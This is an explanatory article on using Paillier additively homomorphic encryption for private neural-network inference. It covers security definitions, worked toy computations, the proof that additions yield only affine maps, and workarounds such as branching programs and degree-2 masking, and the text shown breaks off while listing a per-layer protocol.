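# Paillier encryption and private neural-network inference: why adding under encryption is not enough, and what is added to it

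## What private inference asks for, and how Paillier encryption works

Private inference means running a provider's machine-learning model on a user's data so that the provider does not learn the data and the user does not learn the model. The user (the client) sends a protected input, the provider's machines (the server) compute on it without removing the protection, and the client gets a prediction. One of the simplest kinds of cryptography used for this is Paillier encryption, which Pascal Paillier published in 1999. It lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by a number they know, without the decryption key, and the results stay encrypted. These two operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network, and most research on private inference is about how to compute the rest.

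### One client, one server, two secrets

*Encrypt What Matters* (2026), a paper on encrypted image processing, gives medical images, identity documents and personal photographs as examples of what people now send to hosted neural networks. A hospital that wants such a network to analyze a scan does not want the provider to read the scan. The provider wants to keep the network's weights secret, because these numbers, set by training, make the network worth paying for. In *Jaguar*, Jeong, Jung and colleagues (2026) call this a two-sided privacy problem. The hospital therefore cannot send the scan in readable form, and the provider cannot give the hospital the network.

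Ordinary encryption helps with part of this. OpenAI, for instance, tells its business customers that it encrypts their content at rest (on disk) and in transit (on the network). But outsiders can still get at data while a cloud service processes it in clear text, as Massimo Attoresi points out in *Confidential computing*, an explainer for the European Data Protection Supervisor. The server has to decrypt the data first because it can't do useful arithmetic on an ordinary ciphertext. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's cloud system for AI requests, says that powerful AI hardware "requires unencrypted access to the user's request", and that this rules out end-to-end encryption.

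Once the server has the plaintext, the client depends on the provider's promises about how it will handle the data. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep eligible customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. By contrast, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, saying it cannot otherwise detect attacks spread over many requests. A court can also demand whatever data a provider holds. When The New York Times sought user conversations, OpenAI warned that losing would force it to hand them to the newspaper's lawyers and paid consultants.

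A server that never had the input cannot retain it, hand it over, or inspect it for misuse. Private inference would therefore settle the argument between the two companies entirely in favour of privacy, and not everyone would welcome that.

### What the server has to compute

A neural network is a stack of layers, and a typical layer does two things. First, each of its neurons takes the layer's inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias:

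$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b.$$

For a whole layer, this is $z = Wx + b$, where the matrix $W$ contains the weights. A weighted sum plus a constant is called an affine map. Convolutions in image networks are also affine maps, and they reuse one small set of weights at every position in the image.

Then the layer applies a nonlinear function, the activation, to each $z$. The most familiar one is ReLU:

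$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

So 14 stays 14, and −2 becomes 0. These results are the inputs to the next layer. This step makes depth useful. Without it, two consecutive affine layers would be equivalent to one, since $W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$ is another matrix times $x$ plus another constant.

In the usual arrangement, which *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) uses, the server keeps the model's parameters in plaintext and only the client holds the decryption key. Every product $w_ix_i$ in a weighted sum therefore has one unencrypted factor, the weight $w_i$.

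### What counts as learning nothing

Neither party is supposed to learn the other's secret. The standard definition of this compares the protocol with an ideal world that has a perfectly trusted third party, as Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek describe in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2018). Here, the client would give the third party the scan, the server would give it the weights, and it would compute the prediction and send it to the client. A real protocol is secure if whatever anyone can achieve in it, they could also achieve in the ideal world.

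The definition still allows a client who makes enough queries to learn something about the model, because predictions carry some information about the weights. The protocols usually do not hide the network's shape either. *OptiPrime* (2026) treats the architecture and layer dimensions as public, as do Jeong and colleagues.

How hard the guarantee is to meet depends on how the parties behave. A semi-honest (often called "honest-but-curious") party follows the protocol but studies everything it sees: its own input, its own random choices and every message it receives. A protocol is secure against such a party if a program given only the party's input and output could generate messages that no efficient test could distinguish from the ones the party receives. A malicious party may do anything, such as sending a malformed ciphertext or computing a function other than the agreed one.

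Evans and colleagues concede that semi-honest parties seem a weak threat, but they defend the model for two reasons. Protocols for it often serve as the base for stronger ones, and it fits participants whom everyone trusts to act honestly but who cannot guarantee that nobody will break into their storage later. The hospital's worry is similar, since it probably fears a breach or a subpoena next year more than a provider who tampers with the software today. *Jaguar*, *OptiPrime* and *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* all assume a semi-honest server, and most of the field does the same.

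### Paillier's scheme

To make a key, the client picks two large primes $p$ and $q$ and publishes their product $n = pq$. The primes stay secret. Messages are whole numbers from 0 to $n-1$. To encrypt a message $m$, anyone who knows $n$ picks a random number $r$ below $n$ that shares no factor with it, and computes

$$\mathrm{Enc}(m; r) = (1+n)^m \cdot r^n \bmod n^2.$$

Paillier's *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes* (1999) allowed a family of bases in place of $1+n$. In *Composite-Residuosity Based Cryptography* (2002), he noted that using $1+n$ speeds up encryption without weakening security.

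By the binomial theorem, $(1+n)^m$ expands to $1 + mn$ plus terms that are all multiples of $n^2$, and those terms vanish modulo $n^2$. The first factor is therefore $1 + mn$, which takes one multiplication to compute instead of a long exponentiation. This factor does not hide $m$, since anyone can subtract 1 and divide by $n$. All the secrecy comes from the second factor, $r^n$, which masks the first.

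Decryption strips off the mask. Let $\lambda$ be the least common multiple of $p-1$ and $q-1$. A theorem of Carmichael's guarantees that $r^{n\lambda} = 1 \bmod n^2$ for every permitted $r$. Raising the ciphertext $c$ to the power $\lambda$ therefore wipes out the mask and leaves

$$c^\lambda = (1+n)^{m\lambda} = 1 + m\lambda n \bmod n^2.$$

Write $L(u) = (u-1)/n$ for the operation of subtracting 1 and dividing by $n$. It turns this into $m\lambda$ modulo $n$, and multiplying by the inverse of $\lambda$ gives the message:

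$$m = L(c^\lambda \bmod n^2)\cdot \lambda^{-1} \bmod n.$$

Someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can work out $\lambda$ at once. Someone who knows only $n$ would have to find another way in.

The scheme's security depends on whether another way exists. One in $n$ of the possible ciphertexts is an $n$-th power modulo $n^2$, meaning a mask with no message in it. Paillier's assumption, called the decisional composite residuosity assumption, is that no efficient algorithm can tell these $n$-th powers from random numbers without the factors of $n$. Suppose an eavesdropper knows that $c$ hides either $m_0$ or $m_1$. Dividing $c$ by $(1+n)^{m_0}$ gives an $n$-th power exactly when the message is $m_0$, so an eavesdropper who can recognise $n$-th powers can tell which message $c$ hides. Paillier proved that the two tasks are equivalent. He also showed that breaking the scheme is no harder than factoring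 $n$. Nobody has settled whether it is easier, and in 2002 he wrote that "very few things are known" about the underlying problems.

The random $r$ also prevents a server from identifying a message by guessing. A pixel of a greyscale image has only 256 possible values, so without $r$ a curious server could encrypt all 256 and look for a match. With $r$, every message has an enormous number of ciphertexts. The drawback is that a ciphertext is a number modulo $n^2$, so it takes twice as many bits as $n$.

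### A neuron on encrypted inputs

Multiply two ciphertexts, and the messages in the exponents add:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(m_1; r_1)\cdot \mathrm{Enc}(m_2; r_2) = (1+n)^{m_1+m_2}(r_1r_2)^n = \mathrm{Enc}(m_1+m_2;\; r_1r_2).$$

Raise a ciphertext to a power $k$, and the message gets multiplied by $k$:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(m; r)^k = \mathrm{Enc}(km;\; r^k).$$

Here $k$ has to be a number that the server knows, because the server uses it as an exponent. Its weights qualify. To add the bias $b$, the server multiplies by $1 + bn$, which takes no secret at all. Put together, the weighted sum of a neuron becomes a product of powers:

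$$\mathrm{Enc}(z) = (1+bn)\cdot c_1^{w_1}c_2^{w_2}\cdots c_d^{w_d} \bmod n^2.$$

Small numbers make this easy to check by hand. Let $p = 5$ and $q = 7$, so that $n = 35$ and $n^2 = 1225$. Then $\lambda$ is the least common multiple of 4 and 6, which is 12, and its inverse modulo 35 is 3, because $12 \cdot 3 = 36$. The client's inputs are 3 and 2, and it encrypts them with the random numbers 2 and 3. The server's weights are 2 and 4, with no bias.

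| Who | Computation modulo 1225 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Client | $(1 + 3\cdot 35)\cdot 2^{35} = 106 \cdot 18$ | 683 |
| Client | $(1 + 2\cdot 35)\cdot 3^{35} = 71 \cdot 607$ | 222 |
| Server | $683^2 \cdot 222^4 = 989 \cdot 1031$ | 459 |
| Client | $459^{12}$ | 981 |

The client finishes with $L(981) = 980/35 = 28$ and $28 \cdot 3 = 84$, which is 14 modulo 35. In the clear, the neuron's sum is $2\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 2 = 14$. The server handled only 683, 222 and 459. (With a modulus of 35 it could of course factor $n$ in its head. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.)

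If the server sends back 459 unchanged, though, a client who has followed every rule may be able to work out the provider's secret weights. Each Paillier ciphertext corresponds to exactly one message and one random factor, and the holder of the key can recover both; Paillier's 1999 paper sets out the steps for a related scheme. Here the client reduces 459 modulo 35, which gives 4, and takes the 35th root of 4 modulo 35, which is easy for someone who knows $\lambda$ and gives 9. By the rules above, this 9 must equal $2^{w_1}\cdot 3^{w_2}$ modulo 35, because raising the encrypted inputs to the powers $w_1$ and $w_2$ also raised the client's random numbers to those powers. The client also knows that $3w_1 + 2w_2 = 14$. If it can assume that the weights are single digits, the only possible pairs are (0, 7), (2, 4) and (4, 1), which would give random factors of 17, 9 and 13. Only (2, 4) gives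 9, so the weights are 2 and 4.

The server fixes this by re-randomising the result, which Paillier called self-blinding. It picks a fresh random $s$ and multiplies the result by $s^n$, which is an encryption of zero. With $s = 2$, this gives $459 \cdot 18 = 912$ modulo 1225. This still decrypts to 14, but the random factor is now 18, and over the choice of $s$ every possible factor is equally likely whatever the weights are. Anyone who knew only the number 14 could have produced what the client receives, as semi-honest security requires. The client still learns 14, since re-randomisation hides only how the server arrived at it.

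A malicious server could change the result without the client noticing. Multiplying the ciphertext 912 by 36 adds 1 to the hidden sum, so the client would decrypt 15 instead of 14. *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)*, from the US standards institute NIST, treats this malleability as an essential feature of such schemes, because a ciphertext has to be alterable for anyone to compute on it. Paillier encryption keeps the client's input secret from a cheating server, but on its own it doesn't ensure that the server computed the right thing.

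### Fractions and negative numbers

Neural-network weights are numbers such as 0.37 or −1.2, while Paillier messages are whole numbers from 0 upwards. Fixed-point encoding removes the fractions by multiplying every number by a fixed scale and rounding. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) uses a scale of $2^{16}$, or 65,536, so 1.5 becomes 98,304. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes a system built on Paillier, uses a power of ten.

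Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales. An input of 1.5 times a weight of −0.5 becomes $98{,}304 \times (-32{,}768) = -3{,}221{,}225{,}472$, and dividing by $2^{32}$ gives −0.75. The server must therefore scale its bias by $2^{32}$ before adding it to the product. In the fairness system, the parties keep track of the accumulated scale and remove it after decryption. With Paillier, the server cannot remove it earlier because rounding is neither an addition nor a multiplication by a constant.

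Arithmetic modulo $n$ wraps around, so $-x$ and $n - x$ behave identically, and the upper part of the range can represent negative numbers. If the toy neuron's second weight is changed to −4, which is 31 modulo 35, the result decrypts to 33. The client has to know that 33 means −2, so the two parties agree in advance which part of the range stands for negative numbers. The drug-interaction system, which computes modulo a power of two, uses the upper half. The fairness system uses only the upper third and leaves the middle third empty, so that any result landing there can be recognized as an overflow. With $n = 35$ the empty zone runs from 12 to 23, and the toy neuron's 14 would be flagged. Real keys have much more room. A thousand products of 32-bit numbers add up to less than 75 bits, so a 2,048-bit modulus, the largest in Paillier's 1999 cost estimates, leaves nearly all of each ciphertext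 unused unless several numbers share it.

### Additive, leveled and fully homomorphic schemes

The toy neuron still lacks its activation. The server holds the ciphertext 912, and to apply ReLU it would have to act on whether the encrypted number is negative, which it can't do with any combination of Paillier's two operations. Cryptographers classify encryption schemes by what anyone can compute on ciphertexts without the private key. Additively homomorphic encryption, which includes Paillier, allows any number of additions of hidden values and multiplications by known constants, as long as the result stays within range. Leveled homomorphic encryption also allows hidden values to be multiplied together, up to a number of successive multiplications that the parties fix when they choose the parameters. Fully homomorphic encryption removes that limit, so anyone can evaluate any computable function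 on encrypted data.

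## What additions on ciphertexts can and cannot compute

The ciphertext 912 already encrypts the right answer, because ReLU leaves 14 unchanged. But the server can't know that, so it needs a procedure that works for any encrypted number. A proof of a few lines shows that Paillier's operations can't provide one. The proof covers less than it seems to, because a client can encrypt more than its input, and a server can use less common operations on a ciphertext than addition.

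### Why the result is always affine

Ambrona, Fiore and Soriente (2021), in *Controlled Functional Encryption Revisited*, list three operations that such a scheme allows on ciphertexts: adding two of them, adding a known constant to one, and multiplying one by a known constant. Suppose the server starts from encryptions of $x_1, \dots, x_d$. Every ciphertext it can then produce encrypts a number of the form

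$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_dx_d + b,$$

where the server knows the coefficients. The inputs have this form to begin with ($x_1$ is $1\cdot x_1$ and nothing else), and so does any constant that the server encrypts for itself. Adding two such expressions adds their coefficients. Adding a constant changes only $b$, and multiplying by $k$ multiplies every coefficient by $k$. However long the server goes on, it gets another affine map.

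The server can inspect the ciphertexts before choosing its coefficients, and it can choose them at random, but it can't make them depend noticeably on the hidden values. If its choices differed noticeably between an encrypted −1 and an encrypted 1, they could be used to tell the two messages apart, which the assumption behind Paillier's security rules out.

Now take any affine map of one number, $f(x) = ax + b$. Its values at −1 and 1 always add up to twice its value at 0:

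$$f(-1) + f(1) = (-a + b) + (a + b) = 2b = 2f(0).$$

ReLU has the values 0, 0 and 1 at −1, 0 and 1, so the left side would be 1 and the right side 0. The two sides also differ modulo $n$, because 1 is not a multiple of $n$. The server can still match ReLU at any two of the three points. The constant 0 is correct at −1 and 0, and the identity is correct at 0 and 1. With the toy modulus of 35, $18x + 18$ equals $(x+1)/2$, because 18 is the inverse of 2. It is correct at −1 and 1, but gives 18 instead of 0 at 0.

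Adding more layers does not help, because consecutive affine layers are equivalent to a single affine layer. A server that evaluated a hundred-layer network with Paillier and skipped the activations would compute something one layer could compute, using about a hundred times as much computation.

ReLU is the simplest of several common neural-network functions that additions on ciphertexts cannot compute. Many image networks shrink their data by max-pooling, which keeps the largest of a few neighbouring values. Since $\max(x, 0) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, a server that could take maxima could also apply ReLU, so max-pooling is ruled out too. Averaging the neighbours instead is affine. Softmax, which turns a list of scores $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, is not affine either. With two scores, $z$ and 0, the first probability is 0.5 at $z = 0$ and about 0.99995 at $z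 = 10$. An affine map through those two points would reach about 1.5 at $z = 20$, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add an obstacle that has nothing to do with activations. A transformer represents each piece of text, or token, by a vector $x_i$, and its attention step measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. It multiplies the vectors by weight matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Qx_i$ and a key $k_j = W_Kx_j$, and then takes the dot product of the two:

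$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j.$$

The server can compute encryptions of $q_i$ and $k_j$, because both are affine in the client's input. But every term of their dot product is a product of two hidden numbers. If the client doubles all its inputs, the score quadruples, whereas the output of an affine map that is 0 at 0 would only double. After a softmax, the network multiplies the probabilities by a third set of vectors that also depend on the input, so each attention layer contains two rounds of such products. For 128 tokens and a width of 768, the size of a small language model, the scores alone take $128^2 \times 768$, or about 12.6 million, products of hidden numbers per layer.

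The server also can't compute an ordinary weighted sum when both the weights and the inputs are encrypted, because each $w_ix_i$ is then a product of two encrypted values. For example, a group of hospitals might rent a cloud machine to run their own model but trust the cloud with neither the model nor the scans. The server then couldn't finish even the first layer. One factor in each product has to be unencrypted, but it can be either one. A provider could encrypt its weights under its own key and send them to the client, who would then compute the weighted sum on an unencrypted input.

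### How firm the limit is

The proof covers only the three operations. A Paillier ciphertext is an ordinary number, so a server can also manipulate it in other ways, such as reversing its digits. Nobody has proved that such manipulations cannot turn $\mathrm{Enc}(m_1)$ and $\mathrm{Enc}(m_2)$ into $\mathrm{Enc}(m_1m_2)$. No published algorithm does this, and one that did would make Paillier encryption fully homomorphic, because $1 - xy$ is the NAND of two bits $x$ and $y$, and NAND gates suffice to build any circuit.

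A proof that every scheme with both operations is insecure would rule out such an algorithm. *Algorithms for Black-Box Fields and their Application to Cryptography* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) proves a similar result. It shows that an attacker can break, in sub-exponential time, any scheme that lets people add and multiply hidden numbers modulo $n$. Sub-exponential time here is slower than any polynomial in the length of $n$ but much faster than trying every key.

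The argument assumes an attacker who cannot look inside ciphertexts but can add and multiply them, encrypt known numbers, and check whether two ciphertexts hold the same number. The attacker wants to recover an encrypted number modulo a prime $p$. Following an idea of Ueli Maurer, the attacker treats this number as one coordinate of a point on an elliptic curve. Adding points on the curve takes only field arithmetic, so the attacker can do it on ciphertexts. If the number of points on the curve has only small prime factors, the attacker can compare ciphertexts to find, one factor at a time, which multiples of some known points add up to the hidden point. Computing the same sum without encryption then reveals the number.

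Multiplication is what makes this possible. With addition alone, Nechaev and Shoup had shown, an attacker who can only compare boxes needs about $\sqrt{p}$ steps, or $2^{512}$ for a 1,024-bit prime. The leading term in Boneh and Lipton's running time comes to roughly $2^{197}$. (They need an unproved but widely used assumption about how common numbers with small factors are.)

Boneh and Lipton's theorem does not apply to Paillier. Their attack repeatedly checks whether two ciphertexts hide the same message, and Paillier's random factor prevents anyone without the key from doing this. They say in a footnote that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic encryption. Their attack on a scheme with a composite $n$ also begins by factoring $n$, and anyone who has factored a Paillier modulus can already compute the private key.

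Later work on sealed boxes did not close the gap either. Maurer and Raub's *Black-Box Extension Fields and the Inexistence of Field-Homomorphic One-Way Permutations* (2007) gave an efficient attack for fields built from a small prime, such as those with $2^k$ elements. The attacker must again be able to check equality, and Paillier's messages don't form such a field. Altmann, Jager and Rupp's *On Black-Box Ring Extraction and Integer Factorization* (2008) studied the case closest to Paillier, in which $n$ has at least two different prime factors. It showed that an efficient method for opening boxes in this case would give an efficient method for factoring $n$, and concluded that this "might be an indicator that secure ring-homomorphic encryption schemes exist".

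If anything, these results leave room for a way to multiply two Paillier ciphertexts without breaking the encryption, though it would be unwise to rely on one being found. The statement "Paillier can't multiply two ciphertexts" means that no method is known, which is weaker than the affine result, a proven theorem.

### Where a weighted sum is enough

Many useful models apply one affine map and then a simple function. *PINFER* (Joye and Petitcolas, 2019) writes such models as $g(\theta^\top x)$, where $\theta$ holds the weights. In linear regression, $g$ is the identity. In a support vector machine, which sorts inputs into two classes, $g$ takes the sign. In logistic regression, $g$ is the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns a score into a probability.

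Since the client will see the prediction anyway, it can apply $g$ itself. It sends its encrypted features, the server returns an encryption of $\theta^\top x$, and the client decrypts this and applies $g$. This takes one request and one response, and the answer is exact up to fixed-point rounding. An earlier approach kept the sigmoid on the server by approximating it with a polynomial evaluated under fully homomorphic encryption. According to Joye and Petitcolas, a degree-7 polynomial gave about two correct decimal digits.

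Returning the exact score lets the client learn the model. Say the model has 784 weights, one per pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and a bias. An all-black image returns the bias, and an image with a single 1 in it returns the bias plus one weight, so 785 queries reveal the entire model. For logistic regression this is no worse than returning exact probabilities, because the client can recover the score from the probability $p$ as $\ln(p/(1-p))$. For a classifier it reveals more than the class, which would give the client only one bit per query. Joye and Petitcolas avoid this leak by adding a private comparison to the protocol, so that the client learns only the sign of the score, still in one round trip.

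Similarity search also fits. Face-recognition systems and search engines often represent each item as a vector and compare vectors by their dot product. If the client encrypts its vector $u$ and the server holds its own vectors $v$ in the clear, every $u \cdot v$ is a weighted sum. Other systems compare by squared distance, and there something interesting happens:

$$\|u - v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 - 2\,u\cdot v + \|v\|^2.$$

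The server cannot compute $\|u\|^2$, because it is a sum of squares of encrypted numbers. The client computes it before encrypting and sends it as one more ciphertext. The distance is then an affine function of the encrypted values the server received.

### Encrypting more than the input

That trick generalises because the proof limits the server to affine maps of the numbers the client encrypted, and the client can encrypt more than its raw input. If it also encrypts every product of two inputs, the server can evaluate any quadratic polynomial as a weighted sum. If it encrypts every product of up to four inputs, the server can evaluate polynomials of degree 4.

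*Oblivious Polynomial Evaluation and Oblivious Neural Learning* (Chang and Lu, 2001) uses a version of this idea without homomorphic encryption. The party with the input $x$ computes its powers, multiplies each by 1, 2, 4 and so on, and hides each result with random noise. The party with the polynomial then uses oblivious transfer to collect the hidden numbers that match the binary digits of its coefficients. In oblivious transfer, a receiver gets one of two messages and the sender does not learn which. The party with the polynomial adds up the numbers it collected and returns the total, and the first party subtracts the noise. The paper also applies this protocol to neural networks.

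The problem is the number of products. In the 784-pixel example, each product takes one ciphertext, which is 512 bytes with a 2,048-bit modulus.

| Degree of the products | Number of products | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the pixels themselves) | 784 | 0.4 MB |
| 2 | 307,720 | 158 MB |
| 3 | 80.6 million | 41 GB |
| 4 | 15.9 billion | 8 TB |

If a network's activation squares its input, which is about the simplest nonlinear function, two layers are enough to produce polynomials of degree 4. The degree doubles with each layer, so ten layers produce degree 1,024. Packing several products into one ciphertext would lower the totals, but even fifty per ciphertext would leave 160 GB at degree 4 for a 784-byte image.

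ReLU isn't a polynomial, and for functions like it the client can use a one-hot encoding. Suppose a value $v$ can only be −1, 0 or 1. The client sends three ciphertexts, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the place of the actual value and 0 in the other two. Call the hidden numbers $e_{-1}$, $e_0$ and $e_1$. Then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v) = 0\cdot e_{-1} + 0\cdot e_0 + 1\cdot e_1,$$

which is a weighted sum. So is any other function of $v$, however jagged, since the server only has to put the function's values in as weights. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the result is affine in the three new numbers and not in $v$.

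Encoding an 8-bit value takes 256 ciphertexts, or 131 KB. A function that depends on two such values together needs one ciphertext for each possible pair, or 65,536 ciphertexts and 34 MB. A function of three values needs 8.6 GB. If a model only adds up separate functions of each pixel, the client can encode the pixels one by one, and 784 pixels take about 103 MB.

A neural network's activations act on the weighted sums $z = Wx + b$, and the client can't send a one-hot encoding of $z$ because it doesn't know the weights. The server can't produce one from an ordinary encryption of $z$ either, because checking whether an entry of $z$ equals 7 is not an affine map. One-hot encoding therefore allows only one nonlinear step, at the start, when the client still knows all the values.

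### Ciphertexts inside ciphertexts

Ishai and Paskin's *Evaluating Branching Programs on Encrypted Data* (2007) gives a way to take many nonlinear steps in a row with a scheme that only supports addition. The method runs branching programs, which are flow charts. Each node tests one bit of the input to choose between two arrows, and the end node reached gives the output. Decision trees are branching programs, and so are the finite automata that match patterns in text. A program's length is the number of steps on its longest path, and its size is its total number of arrows.

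Consider a node that looks at the bit $x$ and leads to an output $s_0$ if $x = 0$ and $s_1$ if $x = 1$. The result is

$$s_0 + x\,(s_1 - s_0).$$

The server knows $s_0$ and $s_1$, so this formula is affine in $x$, and the server needs only an encryption of $x$. One level up, the node has to choose between two results that the server holds only as ciphertexts, $c_0$ and $c_1$. The server can't read the results, but the ciphertexts are themselves numbers that it knows, so it can use them as constants in the same formula. For this it needs an encryption of the next bit under a scheme whose messages are large enough to hold a whole ciphertext.

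Damgård and Jurik's generalisation of Paillier encryption offers exactly this. For any whole number $e$ from 1 up to a limit that no practical use approaches, messages run from 0 to $n^e - 1$, and a ciphertext is

$$\mathrm{Enc}_e(m; r) = (1+n)^m \cdot r^{n^e} \bmod n^{e+1}.$$

With $e = 1$ this is Paillier's scheme. A Paillier ciphertext is a number below $n^2$, so it fits into a message of the scheme with $e = 2$, whose ciphertexts fit into messages with $e = 3$, and so on, all with the same key. The protocol then goes as follows:

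1. The client encrypts each bit of its input and sends the ciphertexts.
2. The server writes on each end node its output value.
3. At each node one step above the end, the server computes $\mathrm{Enc}_1(s_0 + x(s_1 - s_0))$, re-randomises it, and writes the resulting ciphertext on the node.
4. At each node one step higher, it applies the same formula to the two ciphertexts written below, using an encryption of the relevant bit with $e = 2$. It then moves up again, raising $e$ by 1 at each level.
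5. It sends the client the ciphertext written on the starting node.
6. The client decrypts as many times as the program is long.

With the toy key, $n = 35$, this is enough to multiply two hidden bits. The program reads $x_1$ and outputs $x_2$ if it is 1, or 0 if it is 0. Suppose both bits are 1. The server prepares a Paillier encryption of $x_2$, such as 648, for the branch where $x_1 = 1$, and an encryption of 0, such as 607, for the other branch. It then computes $\mathrm{Enc}_2(607 + x_1\cdot 41)$. The client removes the outer layer to get 648, then decrypts that to get 1. Had $x_1$ been 0, the client would have found 607, which decrypts to 0. The server selects one of two ciphertexts without multiplying two hidden numbers, and the client decrypts twice to get the product.

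Damgård and Jurik's scheme matters here because it keeps nested ciphertexts short. Each level adds only the length of $n$, or 2,048 bits. A Paillier ciphertext is twice as long as its message, so nesting ordinary Paillier encryption, with a larger modulus at each level, would double the length each time. Ishai and Paskin also found that the client doesn't need to send each bit in every size, because the server can shrink a large ciphertext of 0 or 1 by reducing it modulo a lower power of $n$. The upload grows with the number of input bits times the length of the program, and the reply grows only with the length of the program.

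Neither the client's work nor the traffic depends on the program's size. A decision tree with a million nodes takes the client no more work than one of the same depth with a hundred, and the reply does not reveal which size the tree was. With garbled circuits, a technique in which one party prepares an encrypted logic circuit for the other to evaluate, the traffic does grow with the size of the computation. With branching programs, only the server's work depends on the size. In the original protocol, rearranging a program that was not already in levels could square that work. Lipmaa (2008), in *Private Branching Programs*, improved the method so that the work grows in proportion to the program's size.

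The basic protocol assumes that the client follows the rules. Ishai and Paskin give the example of a client that encrypts 2 where it should encrypt 0 or 1. The formula then gives $2s_1 - s_0$. If the two outputs are bits, the four possible pairs $(s_0, s_1)$ give four different results, 0, 2, −1 and 1, so the client learns both outputs instead of one. They also describe a version in which a badly formed query makes the reply useless.

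In principle, a branching program can evaluate a neuron together with its activation. It reads the input bit by bit, keeps a running total of the weighted sum, and outputs the ReLU of the final total. It needs a separate node for every possible total at each step. For 784 pixels of 8 bits and weights between −128 and 127, the program has 6,272 steps and the totals can span up to 26 million values, so it may have tens of billions of nodes. For this one neuron, the reply would be 1.6 MB and the upload about 10 GB.

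The server's computation is a bigger problem. Janneck, Boudi and colleagues implemented the protocol in *Secure Branching Program Evaluation* (2022) and timed it on a machine with 24 virtual cores. A tree of depth 3 took 7.4 seconds, one of depth 5 took 43 seconds, and one of depth 9 took 816 seconds. Most of that growth comes from the number of nodes, which roughly doubles with each level. A full tree of depth 9 has 511 decision nodes, so each took about 1.6 seconds, compared with a little over 1 second at depth 3. At 1.6 seconds a node, ten billion nodes would take some 500 years, not counting the extra time needed for ciphertexts thousands of levels deep. A better implementation would shorten this a great deal, but hardly by enough. With TFHE, a fully homomorphic scheme, Janneck and colleagues evaluated the depth-9 tree in 2 to 3.5 seconds.

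The server also cannot evaluate the neurons one at a time and combine them afterwards. To feed the next layer, it would have to add up their outputs, but adding two nested ciphertexts adds the ciphertexts directly under the outermost layer as ordinary numbers, which gives a meaningless sum. To add the messages inside, the server would have to multiply those inner ciphertexts modulo a power of $n$. It would therefore need a single program for the whole network that keeps the running totals of all the neurons in a layer at once. With two neurons, the 26 million possible totals become pairs, of which there can be hundreds of trillions.

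### One multiplication of hidden values

A much lighter construction gets a true product out of an additive scheme, once. Catalano and Fiore (2014), in *Boosting Linearly-Homomorphic Encryption to Evaluate Degree-2 Functions on Encrypted Data*, change what the client sends. Instead of $\mathrm{Enc}(m)$, it picks a random mask $u$ and sends the pair

$$\big(m - u,\ \mathrm{Enc}(u)\big).$$

The first number is in the clear, but it is uniformly random because $u$ is, so it reveals nothing as long as the encryption hides $u$. What the server gains is a number that it can multiply by. Given pairs for $m_1$ and $m_2$, with masks $u_1$ and $u_2$, it proceeds in steps that Ambrona and colleagues lay out:

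1. It multiplies the two numbers it can see, which gives $(m_1-u_1)(m_2-u_2)$.
2. It multiplies $\mathrm{Enc}(u_2)$ by the constant $m_1 - u_1$, which gives an encryption of $m_1u_2 - u_1u_2$.
3. It multiplies $\mathrm{Enc}(u_1)$ by the constant $m_2 - u_2$, which gives an encryption of $u_1m_2 - u_1u_2$.
4. It adds up all three. The mixed terms cancel, and what remains is $\mathrm{Enc}(m_1m_2 - u_1u_2)$.

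The client decrypts and adds $u_1u_2$, which it knows. With the toy inputs 3 and 2 and masks 10 and 4, the server sees −7 and −2. The three parts are 14, −28 and −20, which add up to −34, or 1 modulo 35. The client adds $10 \cdot 4 = 40$, which is 5 modulo 35, and gets 6.

In private inference, though, the server must compute sums of many products with secret weights, and the client can't compute the matching sum of mask products without knowing those weights. The server therefore has to send encryptions of the masks with the result, re-randomised so that they don't expose the weights. This adds two ciphertexts for each product in the sum. Catalano and Fiore call the scheme compact only when the server adds at most a constant number of products. They can remove this restriction by using two servers that do not communicate with each other.

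The method is fast for small sums. Bristol Cryptography Blog's *Using linearly homomorphic encryption* (2015), written after Fiore's talk on the work, reports a comparison with BGV, a lattice-based scheme that multiplies ciphertexts directly. For sums of up to ten products, the method, built on an additive scheme by Joye and Libert, took about as long to decrypt as BGV. Its ciphertexts were 25 times shorter, and encryption and operations on ciphertexts were at least 30 times faster.

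Even a full quadratic function of the 784 pixels is manageable this way. The server can group all the terms that contain the first pixel into one product (the first pixel times a weighted sum of all the pixels), do the same with the remaining terms that contain the second pixel, and so on, so 784 products cover all 307,720 terms. With a 2,048-bit modulus, the client uploads 0.6 MB and receives 0.8 MB for each output, instead of uploading 158 MB of precomputed products.

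But the server can do this only once. The result is an ordinary encryption of $m_1m_2 - u_1u_2$, which leaves the server no unencrypted number to use as the next multiplier. Before the server could square that result in a second layer, the client, which alone has the key, would have to decrypt it, correct it, choose a new mask and encrypt it again.

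## First answer: the client decrypts and applies the activations

Only the client can decrypt, and in Catalano and Fiore's method it already has to step in before the server can multiply again. The most direct way to handle a neural network's activations is to involve the client at every layer. The server computes the layer's weighted sums under encryption, the client decrypts them and applies the activation, and they repeat this for the next layer.

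### One round trip per layer

For each layer, the parties take four steps:

1. The client encrypts the layer's inputs and sends them.
2. The server computes the encrypted weighted sums with its own weights, re-randomises them and returns them.
3. The client decrypts the sums and applies the activation to the plain numbers.
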